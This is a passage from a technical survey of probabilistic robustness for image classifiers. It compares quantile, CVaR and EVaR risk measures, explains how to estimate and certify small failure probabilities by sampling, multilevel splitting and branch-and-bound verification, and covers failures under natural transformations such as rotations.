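VaR stands for value at risk, the finance term for this quantile. Robey and colleagues call it the ρ-essential supremum, because it equals the essential supremum at ρ = 0. In the running example, where the loss is 0.1 on 99% of perturbations, 2 on 0.9% and 10 on 0.1%, the quantile is 0.1 at ρ = 0.05, 2 at ρ = 0.005 and 10 at ρ = 0.0005.

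With the 0-1 loss, the quantile is 0 when the local failure probability is at most ρ and 1 otherwise, so its average over inputs is 1 − ProbAcc(ρ). The cross-entropy quantile often also shows whether the local failure probability exceeds ρ. With ten classes, a quantile below 0.69 means that the probability is at most ρ, and a quantile above 2.3 means that it is higher than ρ. A quantile between those values is consistent with either.

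The 2022 paper by Robey and colleagues uses ρ inconsistently. It defines the quantile with ρ as the mass of the ignored tail but writes it as F⁻¹(ρ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the loss. The definition requires F⁻¹(1 − ρ). In the paper's CVaR formula, ρ is the mass outside the tail, so the average over the worst 5% is written as CVaR with subscript 0.95. The training objective uses the subscript 1 − ρ, which makes ρ the tail mass again. In the running example, confusing the two meanings would replace an average loss of 0.64, over the worst 5% of perturbations, with 0.128, over the worst 95%. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, has the same mismatch. In the formulas below, ρ is always the mass of the tail.

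### Averaging over the tail

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. At ρ = 0.01 in the running example, this tail contains all the perturbations with a loss of 2 or 10, so CVaR is (0.009 × 2 + 0.001 × 10)/0.01 = 2.8. At ρ = 0.05, the tail also includes some harmless perturbations, with a total probability of 0.04, which lowers the average to 0.64.

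| Tail mass ρ | Loss quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.154 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 10 |

The tail average includes only part of the harmless group because simpler definitions can average over the wrong fraction of perturbations. At ρ = 0.05 the quantile is 0.1. Averaging all losses of at least 0.1 includes every perturbation and gives the mean, 0.127. Averaging only the losses above 0.1 gives 2.8, the average over the worst 1%. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) splits the group whose loss equals the quantile, so that the tail has a mass of exactly ρ. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) notes that most definitions of the tail average agree when the loss is continuous but can differ when its distribution has jumps.

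Jumps are unavoidable in practice because any finite sample of perturbations has them. With 100 draws and ρ = 0.025, the sample CVaR is the sum of the two largest losses and half the third largest, divided by 2.5.

The quantile does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. If the loss of 10 in the running example rises to 20, or to a million, the quantile at ρ = 0.005 stays at 2. CVaR at the same ρ rises from 3.6 to 5.6 when the loss rises to 20. Rockafellar and Uryasev consider this a very serious shortcoming of the quantile, since it is the same whether the losses beyond the threshold are slightly worse or overwhelming.

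The quantile can also jump when the tolerance ρ barely changes. In the running example, lowering ρ from 1% to 0.99% raises the quantile from 0.1 to 2, but raises CVaR only from 2.80 to 2.81.

Another problem with the quantile is that the quantile of a sum of losses can exceed the sum of their quantiles. Suppose a car has two networks that process the same camera image, and each has a loss of 10 on a different 0.9% of the perturbations and zero on the rest. At ρ = 1%, both quantiles are zero. But the combined loss is 10 on 1.8% of perturbations, so its quantile is 10. CVaR is 9 for each network and 10 for the combination. CVaR is subadditive, which means that the CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs. Subadditivity, which the quantile lacks, is one of the four properties that make a risk measure "coherent" in the finance literature.

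The quantile is still a more direct measure than CVaR when the only question is whether a network makes errors on more than 1% of perturbations. The running example passes that test with a failure probability of exactly 1%, yet its CVaR at ρ = 0.01 is 2.8, which is above the loss that would guarantee an error on a single perturbation.

### The lenient end

At ρ = 1/2 the quantile is the median loss, which can differ from the mean even when the sampling distribution is symmetric, contrary to what Robey and colleagues claim. Suppose a perturbation is a single number δ, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the loss is δ². The sampling distribution is symmetric, but the median loss is 1/4 and the mean is 1/3. If the loss were 1 + δ, the distribution of the loss would also be symmetric, and the median and mean would both be 1. The dissertation omits the claim about symmetry and notes that the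 quantile objective does not approach the average loss as ρ approaches 1.

As ρ goes to 1, the (1 − ρ)-quantile approaches the lowest loss, which is zero for δ² and 0.1 in the running example. CVaR instead reaches the mean at ρ = 1, because the tail then contains every perturbation, and it approaches the essential supremum as ρ goes to zero. For the loss δ², CVaR is (1 − (1 − ρ)³)/(3ρ), which falls from 1 to 1/3 as ρ goes from zero to 1.

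The quantile and CVaR are equal at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 1 they differ unless the loss is constant. Robey and colleagues state that the two are equal at both values, but under their definition the quantile at ρ = 1 is the lowest loss, while CVaR is the mean. They avoid the problem in their training objective by defining ρ = 1 separately as the average loss.

### A formula without the quantile

The definition of CVaR seems to require finding the quantile first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to avoid this for continuous losses, and their 2002 paper extended the approach to losses with jumps. With ρ as the tail mass, the formula is

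$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\max(\ell(h(x+\delta),y)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Raising the trial threshold α by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts Pr[ℓ > α]/ρ times that amount from the second. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction ρ of losses exceed α and rises once fewer do, so the minimum is at the quantile. In the running example at ρ = 0.05, the total is 2.54 at α = 0, 0.64 at α = 0.1 and 2.16 at α = 2.

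At ρ = 0.01, every α from 0.1 to 2 gives the same total of 2.8, because exactly 1% of losses exceed any threshold in that range. Rockafellar and Uryasev define the quantile as the left end of this interval, here 0.1. One formula in the 2022 paper gives the right end, 2, because it requires the loss to stay within the bound with probability strictly greater than 1 − ρ. No bound can meet that requirement at ρ = 0. The formal definition later in the paper uses a weak inequality, which avoids both problems.

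CVaR is easier to optimize than the quantile for much the same reason. According to Rockafellar and Uryasev, a quantile computed from samples can have many local minima, and small changes can make it jump. With the formula above, an optimizer can adjust α and the decision variables together, and any solution with a low CVaR also has a low quantile, because the quantile never exceeds CVaR. For a neural network, the search for α is convex and so has no false minima, but the search over the network's parameters isn't convex because the loss isn't convex in them. Robey and colleagues chose CVaR for training for these reasons, and describe it as the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile.

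### An adversary with a limit

CVaR is also the highest expected loss that an adversary can cause by changing the sampling distribution, if no perturbation may become more than 1/ρ times as likely as before:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=\sup_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)]\ :\ \frac{dQ}{dr}\le\frac1\rho\Big\}$$

Here dQ/dr is the density of the new distribution Q relative to the sampling distribution r. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) gives an equivalent description in terms of convex functions. At ρ = 0.05, the adversary can increase probabilities by at most a factor of 20. In the running example, it raises the probability of a loss of 10 from 0.1% to 2% and that of a loss of 2 from 0.9% to 18%, and must leave the remaining 80% on harmless perturbations. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.64, as before. At ρ = 1, the adversary cannot change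 the distribution, so the result is the mean.

This relates ρ to the number of tries an attacker gets. An attacker who draws k random perturbations and submits the worst makes no perturbation more than k times as likely as in a single draw, so the expected loss is at most CVaR at ρ = 1/k. In the running example, the worst of 100 draws has an expected loss of 2.07, compared with a CVaR of 2.8 at ρ = 0.01. A tester who estimates CVaR at ρ = 0.01 by taking the largest loss from 100 draws will therefore underestimate it on average.

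The dual form also shows that CVaR protects against using the wrong noise model, provided that the true noise has a density at most 1/ρ times the assumed one. This condition is hard to meet in high dimensions. Suppose a tester samples uniformly within radius ε, and the real noise is uniform within 0.99ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the real density is 1/0.99³⁰⁷², or about 26 trillion, times the assumed one. The limit at ρ = 0.01 is 100, so CVaR is not guaranteed to bound the mean loss under the real noise.

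### Entropic value at risk

Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced a stricter measure, EVaR, that connects the tail mass ρ with the soft maximum. It starts from the Chernoff inequality, which bounds the probability of a large loss: for any t > 0, the probability that the loss is at least u is no more than e^(−tu) times the mean of e^(tℓ). Setting this bound equal to ρ and solving for u gives a value that is never below the quantile. EVaR is the lowest such value over all t:

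$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho=\inf_{t>0}\Big\{R_t+\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{t}\Big\}$$

R_t is the soft maximum of the loss at exponent t. A tester chooses ρ, and the formula determines t. In the running example, EVaR is 5.40 at ρ = 0.05, 7.52 at ρ = 0.01 and 10 at ρ = 0.001.

EVaR has a dual form too, in which the adversary may choose any distribution Q whose relative entropy from r is at most ln(1/ρ). With the soft maximum, the adversary pays a price per unit of relative entropy, whereas here there is a fixed budget. Relative entropy is the average under Q of ln(dQ/dr). If the density ratio never exceeds 1/ρ, that average cannot exceed ln(1/ρ), so every distribution allowed for CVaR is also allowed for EVaR. This proves the second half of the ordering

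$$\mathrm{VaR}_\rho\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho\le\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho\le\operatorname{ess\,sup}\ell$$

EVaR is the tightest upper bound on the quantile and CVaR that can be derived from the Chernoff inequality. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) calls it the tightest upper bound on both, but CVaR is itself a tighter bound on the quantile. Like CVaR, EVaR equals the mean at ρ = 1 and approaches the essential supremum as ρ goes to zero.

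An entropy budget lets the adversary concentrate on a very rare region, because it limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, which grows slowly even when the ratio is huge. At ρ = 0.01 in the running example, the adversary's best choice raises the probability of a loss of 10 from 0.1% to about 75%. That is a factor of nearly 750, while CVaR would allow only 100. The difference is far larger for rarer regions. In the next table, the loss is M in one region and zero elsewhere, ρ is again 0.01, and the quantile is zero in every row.

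| Probability of the region | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% of M | 75% of M |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% of M | 38% of M |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% of M | 25% of M |

So the same ρ = 1% means quite different things in the two measures. CVaR counts a rare region in proportion to its probability, whereas EVaR behaves more like a q-norm, which at q = 10 would count the one-in-a-billion region at 13% of M. This also makes EVaR hard to estimate, because a few hundred random draws would almost certainly miss that region and give an estimate of zero.

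EVaR also responds to changes outside the tail. If the harmless loss in the running example rises from 0.1 to 0.5, CVaR at ρ = 0.01 stays at 2.8, while EVaR rises from 7.52 to 7.62. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) proves that for continuous distributions EVaR always rises when some losses rise and none fall, whereas the quantile and CVaR need not. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) defines a family of measures that runs from CVaR to EVaR by replacing relative entropy with Rényi entropy, which generalizes it with an adjustable order.

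### How far the tail is from the worst case

The running example has an unusually lopsided loss. The loss of the equal-weight linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images is nearly normal if it rises linearly as the score falls. Rockafellar and Uryasev give formulas for the quantile and CVaR of a normal loss, and the EVaR of a normal loss is √(2 ln(1/ρ)) standard deviations above the mean. The table lists all three in standard deviations above the mean.

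| Tail mass ρ | Loss quantile | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 2.45 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.03 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 4.95 | 5.26 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 6.16 | 6.44 |

The worst perturbation is at 96 standard deviations. For this classifier, the choice among the three measures hardly matters, and none of them comes near the worst case at any tolerance a tester would plausibly choose.

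Robey and colleagues suggest CVaR as a score for trained networks and plot it for CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST as the average loss over the worst 5% of perturbations. The networks they trained to minimize CVaR had the lowest values.

The q-norms that Rice and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 also give an upper bound on CVaR. The average loss over the worst fraction ρ is at most ρ^(−1/q) times the q-norm, because the tail cannot contribute more than the whole average of ℓ^q. For their standard network, the norm of 0.841 at q = 10 means that CVaR at ρ = 1/500 is at most about 1.57. The largest loss in 500 random draws averaged about 1.22, which is an approximate lower bound because the expected maximum of k draws cannot exceed CVaR at ρ = 1/k. The average loss over the worst 0.2% of perturbations is therefore probably between 1.2 and 1.6, less than a tenth of the 18.142 that PGD found. The upper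 bound depends on the sampler's estimate of the norm, which can be too low.

For the adversarially trained network, the same reasoning puts CVaR at ρ = 0.002 between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with a PGD loss of 1.411. The standard network has the lower CVaR at ρ = 1, where CVaR is the mean loss (0.453 versus 0.733), but the higher CVaR at ρ = 0.002. Averaging over only the worst 0.2% of random perturbations therefore reverses the ranking, even though almost none of them are as damaging as those an attack finds.

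## How are very small failure probabilities estimated and certified?

The simplest estimate of a local failure probability p is k/n, where k is the number of failures in n random perturbations of the input. If the perturbations are drawn independently, k follows a binomial distribution, which determines how far k/n is likely to be from p.

### Plain sampling

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains every failure probability p that the observed number of failures does not rule out. If k failures are observed in n draws, its one-sided 95% upper limit is the p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. With no failures, this limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/n. The limit is 2.95% after 100 draws with no failures and 4.66% after 100 draws with one. To claim a failure probability below 1% at this confidence level, a tester needs 299 draws with no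 failures, 473 with one or 628 with two.

One hundred draws can never show with 95% confidence that an input passes at ρ = 1%. Robey and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per image to measure random-noise accuracy, and Zhao lists their estimator as simple Monte Carlo (plain sampling). If they also used these draws to compute ProbAcc(0.01), an image passed when at most one draw failed. That rule misjudges many images whose failure probability is near 1%.

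| True failure probability | Correct result at ρ = 1% | Chance of passing with 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | pass | 91% |
| 1% | pass | 74% |
| 2% | fail | 40% |
| 3% | fail | 19% |
| 5% | fail | 4% |

If a classifier had a 2% failure probability on every image, its true ProbAcc(0.01) would be zero, but the measured value would be about 40%, no matter how large the test set.

The standard CIFAR-10 network is less prone to this error because few of its images are near the threshold. Its ProbAcc was 79.17% at ρ = 0.01 and 84.20% at ρ = 0.05, so if each value came from 100 draws, about 5% of the images had two to five failures. An image with a 2% failure probability has a 58% chance of having two to five failures and a 40% chance of passing at ρ = 0.01. At higher failure probabilities, the chance of passing is even smaller relative to the chance of having two to five failures. Images that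 fail on 2% of perturbations or more can therefore account for at most about 3.5 points of the 79.17%.

A tester can be stricter and require 299 draws without a failure. An image with a failure probability above 1% then passes less than 5% of the time, but an image at 0.5%, which should pass, fails the test 78% of the time. The 5% limit also applies to each image separately. To be 95% confident that every passing image in a test set of 10,000 has a failure probability of at most 1%, the tester needs to require 1,215 draws per image without a failure, or about 12 million draws in total.

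Smaller tolerances require many more draws. The 500 draws per image that Rice and colleagues used for q-norms would be enough for ρ = 1%, but ρ = 0.1% takes 2,995 draws without a failure, and ρ = one in a million takes about 3 million. Estimating p with a standard error of 10% of p, rather than just bounding it, takes about 100/p draws. The same sample-size requirements apply to searching for a rare language model output by sampling.

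### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the rare event into a chain of more common ones. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, comes from a technique that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for simulating particles. It uses the function s from their definition of the violation probability. The value of s rises as a perturbation comes closer to causing a failure, and is zero or positive when the perturbation causes one.

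The algorithm starts with N random perturbations and sorts them by s. It sets the first level at the score that the top 10% reach, and discards the rest. It then draws from the survivors, with replacement, until it has N perturbations again. Many of these are duplicates, so it moves each one with M steps of Metropolis–Hastings sampling. If the sampling distribution is uniform, a step keeps a small random change only if the perturbation stays inside the neighborhood and its score stays at or above the current level. The moved perturbations are then approximately random draws from the region above that level. The algorithm sorts them, sets a higher level and repeats until the level reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the surviving shares:

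$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big[s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big],\qquad L_0=-\infty,\quad L_K=0$$

Webb and colleagues call the surviving share ρ, but it has nothing to do with the tolerance ρ.

The earlier linear classifier, with a margin of 5 standard deviations of the random shift, shows how the levels progress. With perfect sampling, the algorithm would go through these stages:

| Stage | Shift toward the boundary, in standard deviations | Share that reaches it | Product so far |
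|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 4.26 | 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 4.75 | 10% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 5.00 | 29% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the six rounds of moves take 60 million evaluations of the classifier. The standard error would ideally be about 7.5% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need about 620 million draws to match it. The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For a failure probability of 10⁻¹², splitting would need 110 million evaluations and plain sampling about 10¹⁴.

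Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 can fail and 328 cannot. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, while plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws found no failure for 8 of the 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling.

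They then tested larger networks, including one with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while plain sampling with 5 million draws took about an hour. The two methods gave matching estimates wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

### How far to trust the smallest estimates

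If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero and the algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the product falls below a floor and report a failure probability of zero. In one experiment, the floor was exp(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

Plain sampling cannot confirm the smallest failure probabilities. When Webb and colleagues checked how their method's settings affected bias, they used only properties with failure probabilities above about 3 in 10 million. Their estimates varied very little over 30 repeated runs, but this does not rule out bias, because a biased method can repeat the same error every time.

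The main source of bias is the moving step. The estimate is unbiased if the samples at each level are perfect draws and s has a continuous distribution, but in practice the moved perturbations stay correlated with the survivors they started from. Webb and colleagues found that keeping 25% or 50% of the samples at each level, instead of 10%, biased the estimates for rarer failures unless they used many more steps. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST, which has about a quarter as many input values. The method could also miss a narrow failure region surrounded by perturbations with low scores, because the early levels would discard the samples nearest to it.

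A positive estimate proves that failures exist, because the algorithm returns one only after finding a perturbation that causes a failure. The algorithm can return zero even when failures exist, if it doesn't find any. Webb and colleagues compared the method with a verifier on 50 MNIST images during robustness training. The share of images that the verifier certified is a lower bound on the share with no failures, and the share with a zero estimate is an upper bound. At the larger radii of 0.2 and 0.3, the verifier ran out of memory, so only the upper bound was available.

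Even a correct estimate at the floor gives little information about attacks. If an equal-weight linear classifier with 784 inputs had a failure probability of exp(−250), an attacker would need a perturbation of only about 44% of the radius to cause an error. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that someone who faces an effective adversary may care more about the distance to the nearest failure than about the probability of failure.

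### More efficient estimators

Testers often need to know only whether p is below some critical level. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) treats this as a hypothesis test and proves guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples. According to Zhao, it uses a variant of splitting called "last particle", which discards one sample at a time instead of 90% of them.

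The algorithm removes the sample with the lowest score and replaces it with a copy of another sample, which it then moves. Each removal multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. If every replacement were an independent draw from above the current level, which is again only approximately true, the number of removals before all N samples fail would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), giving exact error probabilities. Under this assumption, a tester with 100 samples who has made about 1,440 removals without finishing can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million. At 100 steps per replacement, that takes about 144,000 evaluations, compared with 3 million for plain sampling.

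Webb and colleagues suggested replacing their undirected random walk with a sampler that follows gradients. Zhao describes a 2023 method that does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, attribute this method to Tit and colleagues and consider it more efficient than the earlier splitting estimators. However, it needs access to the network's parameters, while splitting needs only the network's outputs. Rice and colleagues also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, combining it with path sampling to estimate q-norms.

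All these estimators assume that the tester knows the sampling distribution. Wang and colleagues propose searching a set of allowed distributions for the one under which the classifier fails most often. They represent this distribution as a mixture of normal distributions and train a small network to choose the mixture. If the set includes every distribution on the neighborhood, the lowest possible score equals adversarial accuracy, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst perturbation. The search can miss the worst distribution, just as an attack can miss the worst perturbation, so the score may be too high.

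### Certificates from linear bounds

A 95% confidence interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true failure probability. A certificate is a proof that this probability is below some number, so it cannot be wrong if its assumptions hold, but the number may be too high to be useful.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) obtains such certificates from existing worst-case verifiers. These verifiers enclose each nonlinear step of a network between two straight lines and combine the lines layer by layer. Let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one other class. The verifier produces a linear function that never exceeds g in the neighborhood, so g is positive wherever the linear function is positive.

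Let a be the weights of this linear function, and μ its value at the original image. A worst-case certificate requires μ to exceed ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For random noise, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean. If each pixel value changes independently and symmetrically by at most ε, and μ is positive, then

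$$\Pr\big[g(x+\delta)\le 0\big]\ \le\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\,\varepsilon^2\,\lVert a\rVert_2^2}\right)$$

where ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. To certify a failure probability of at most 0.01%, μ must be at least 4.29 ε‖a‖₂. With equal weights on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the worst-case requirement is 28 ε‖a‖₂, or 6.5 times as much.

The certified radius grows much less than that. The table gives averages over ten test images for fully connected networks.

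| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius for failure probability at most 0.01% | Radius for failure probability at most 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

The last column shows why the gains are small, since even a certificate that allows failure on 95% of perturbations barely extends the radius. The linear bound must hold throughout the neighborhood, so it loosens as the radius grows and soon becomes negative even at the original image. Most of the looseness therefore comes from the linear bound, and a sharper probability inequality would hardly help. If pixel values span a range of 1, the CIFAR-10 radii are less than a tenth of the usual 8/255.

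The calculation adds only a few binary searches to the worst-case verification, and Weng and colleagues ran it on a laptop. But the formula covers only one alternative class at a time. With ten classes, a tester has to add nine such bounds, so a bound of 0.01% per class becomes 0.09% overall.

The Gaussian version has a more serious gap. Its results are approximations, not proofs, because Gaussian noise can leave the neighborhood where the linear bound applies. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value to a third of the radius so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside, but that figure holds only for a single value. If the noise is independent, all 784 values of an MNIST image stay inside only 12% of the time.

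### Certificates over a whole input distribution

PROVEN certifies one image at a time. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues instead aim to prove a global property, defined by Mangal, Nori and Orso in 2019, that uses a constant k to limit how fast the output may change between nearby inputs. The 2019 algorithm first computes a region that contains every violation and possibly many other inputs. It then draws random samples, concentrated in that region, to produce a statistical estimate of the probability of a violation.

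The later method, PROLIP, avoids random sampling. It assumes that a second network generates the inputs from normally distributed random numbers, and divides the space of those numbers into boxes. For each box, it computes a region containing every input the second network could generate from that box, and an upper limit on how fast the classifier's output can change in that region. If the limit is below k, the box's probability counts toward the proof. Mangal and colleagues only sketch the search that would choose the boxes. A finer division gives tighter limits, but dividing the range of each of ten random numbers into ten intervals creates 10 billion boxes.

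### Branch and bound

Recent verifiers choose which boxes to split as they run. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with one box that covers all allowed inputs and with bounds of 0 and 1 on the failure probability. For each box, the algorithm computes lower and upper limits on the network's output. If these limits show that every input in the box is safe, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. If they show that every input fails, it adds that probability to the lower bound. It splits undecided boxes in two, starting with the most probable.

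Suppose a perturbation is a single number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the network fails when that number exceeds 0.9. The true failure probability is 5%. If we cut the range at 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 and compute exact limits on the output in each interval, only the interval between 0.875 and 0.9375 remains undecided. The failure probability is then between 3.1% and 6.25%.

The bounds are valid whenever the algorithm stops. Boetius and colleagues prove that, with suitable rules for choosing and cutting boxes, the bounds converge to the true value as long as outputs exactly on the decision boundary have probability zero. They tested the algorithm on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The table shows bounds on the violation rate of one safety property for three of these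 networks, computed on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor. The exact rates come from a different verifier, ProVe_SLR, which ran on more powerful hardware.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min |
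| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min |

A second test bounded the probability of each possible answer when two of the five inputs vary. This took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier verifier needed 33 minutes on better hardware.

Guaranteed bounds take much more computation than a statistical estimate. For the first network in the table, 100,000 random draws would give a 95% interval of about 1.36% to 1.50%, far narrower than the bounds after an hour, and a network this small could process the draws almost immediately. The interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, whereas the bounds can miss it only through rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which Boetius and colleagues leave for later work.

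The number of inputs seems to limit the method more than the size of the network. Boetius and colleagues used census data to check whether small networks predict high incomes at similar rates for men and women. The checks finished within 30 minutes with up to seven input variables but took more than an hour with eight. With four variables, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took hardly longer to check than a network of ten, though the larger networks may not have had more complicated decision boundaries. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of every input value once would produce about 10⁹²⁵ boxes.

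## What changes when perturbations are natural transformations or come from a generative model?

When a camera tilts by ten degrees, most pixel values in the photograph change, many of them by far more than 8/255. Yet a single number, the angle, describes the whole change. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write such changes as a function G(x, δ), which takes an image x and a list of parameters δ and returns the transformed image. The parameters might be an angle, a brightness shift or an amount of snow. The local failure probability becomes

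$$p(x,y)=\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[h(G(x,\delta))\neq y\big]$$

where the sampling distribution r now covers parameters instead of pixel changes. Pixel noise is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ. ProbAcc, q-norms, quantiles and CVaR all carry over unchanged, because they use only the losses of the sampled perturbations.

### Fewer parameters and a smaller gap

The √(3d) ratio between the worst-case and random shifts of a linear score also holds if the score depends equally on d parameters, each drawn uniformly from its range. Random draws therefore come much closer to the worst case when there are few parameters. The ratio is 96 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but 4.9 for eight parameters and 1.7 for one.

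Rice and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks under a five-parameter set of transformations: horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and crops of up to 4 pixels in each direction. They estimated the q-norms on the first 1,000 test images with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, using 500 exponents with 20 steps each. The last column is the highest loss the sampler found for each image, averaged over the images.

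| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| Random transformations | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

For the standard network under transformations, the norm at q = 1,000 is 87% of the highest loss found, compared with 28% of the PGD loss under pixel noise. The mean losses in the two tests are almost the same, at 0.444 and 0.453, so the gap between the norm and the highest loss is smaller under transformations because the worst transformation found is much less damaging than the worst pixel change. At q = 10, however, transformations are the harder test for this network, with a norm of 2.450 compared with 0.841 under pixel noise.

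The next table compares the measured norms with those of the linear example, where the loss is zero if the score rises and proportional to the drop if it falls. Each entry is the q-norm divided by the worst loss.

| q | Linear, 1 parameter | Linear, 8 parameters | Linear, 3,072 pixel values | Spatial test, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 10 | 73% | 36% | 1.9% | 44% |
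| 100 | 95% | 77% | 6.3% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% | 20% | 87% |

The measured shares look like those of a problem with a few parameters. I would not conclude more than that from the match with eight parameters, because a real network's loss is not linear in the angle or the scale.

The 87% may be too high, because the same random walk produced both the norm and the highest loss. If the walk missed a bad combination of angle and crop, both numbers would be too low. A grid search could check this with little compute. The 21 angles, 21 scales, 25 crops and two orientations give 22,050 versions of each image, about twice the 10,000 steps the sampler took.

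Random training examples also cover the range of five transformation parameters far better than that of 3,072 pixel values. Training on random transformations lowered the highest loss found from 5.625 to 2.021, a 64% reduction, while training on random pixel noise lowered the PGD loss by only 22%.

### The distribution of the parameters

The choice of sampling distribution can matter even when the gap is small. Suppose a test allows rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, and a classifier gets an image right at every angle up to 25 degrees and wrong beyond that. The failing angles make up 10 of the 60 degrees, so uniform sampling gives a failure rate of 16.7%. A Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cut off at ±30, rarely produces such large angles, so it gives a lower failure rate.

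| Distribution of the angle, within ±30° | Local failure probability | Result at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.7% | fails |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 15° | 5.2% | fails |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10° | 0.97% | passes |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 5° | about 1 in 2 million | passes |

The classifier, the image and the allowed angles are the same in every row, and a worst-case test would fail the image in all of them. Reporting only "rotations up to 30 degrees, ρ = 0.05" therefore doesn't specify the test. Angles can at least be measured, so an engineer could record how far a mounted camera tilts and use those angles as the sampling distribution.

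Sampling the parameters uniformly is still a choice of distribution over images, because the result depends on how G is parameterized. For example, suppose δ lies between −1 and 1, and a classifier fails when brightness rises by more than 0.15. If G changes brightness by 0.3δ, uniform sampling gives a failure probability of 25%. If G changes it by 0.3δ³, most draws produce tiny changes and the failure probability is 10.3%. Adversarial accuracy is the same for both versions because they can produce the same set of images.

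With several parameters, a small region of parameter volume dδ turns into a piece of the image surface with area

$$\sqrt{\det(J^{\top}J)}\;d\delta$$

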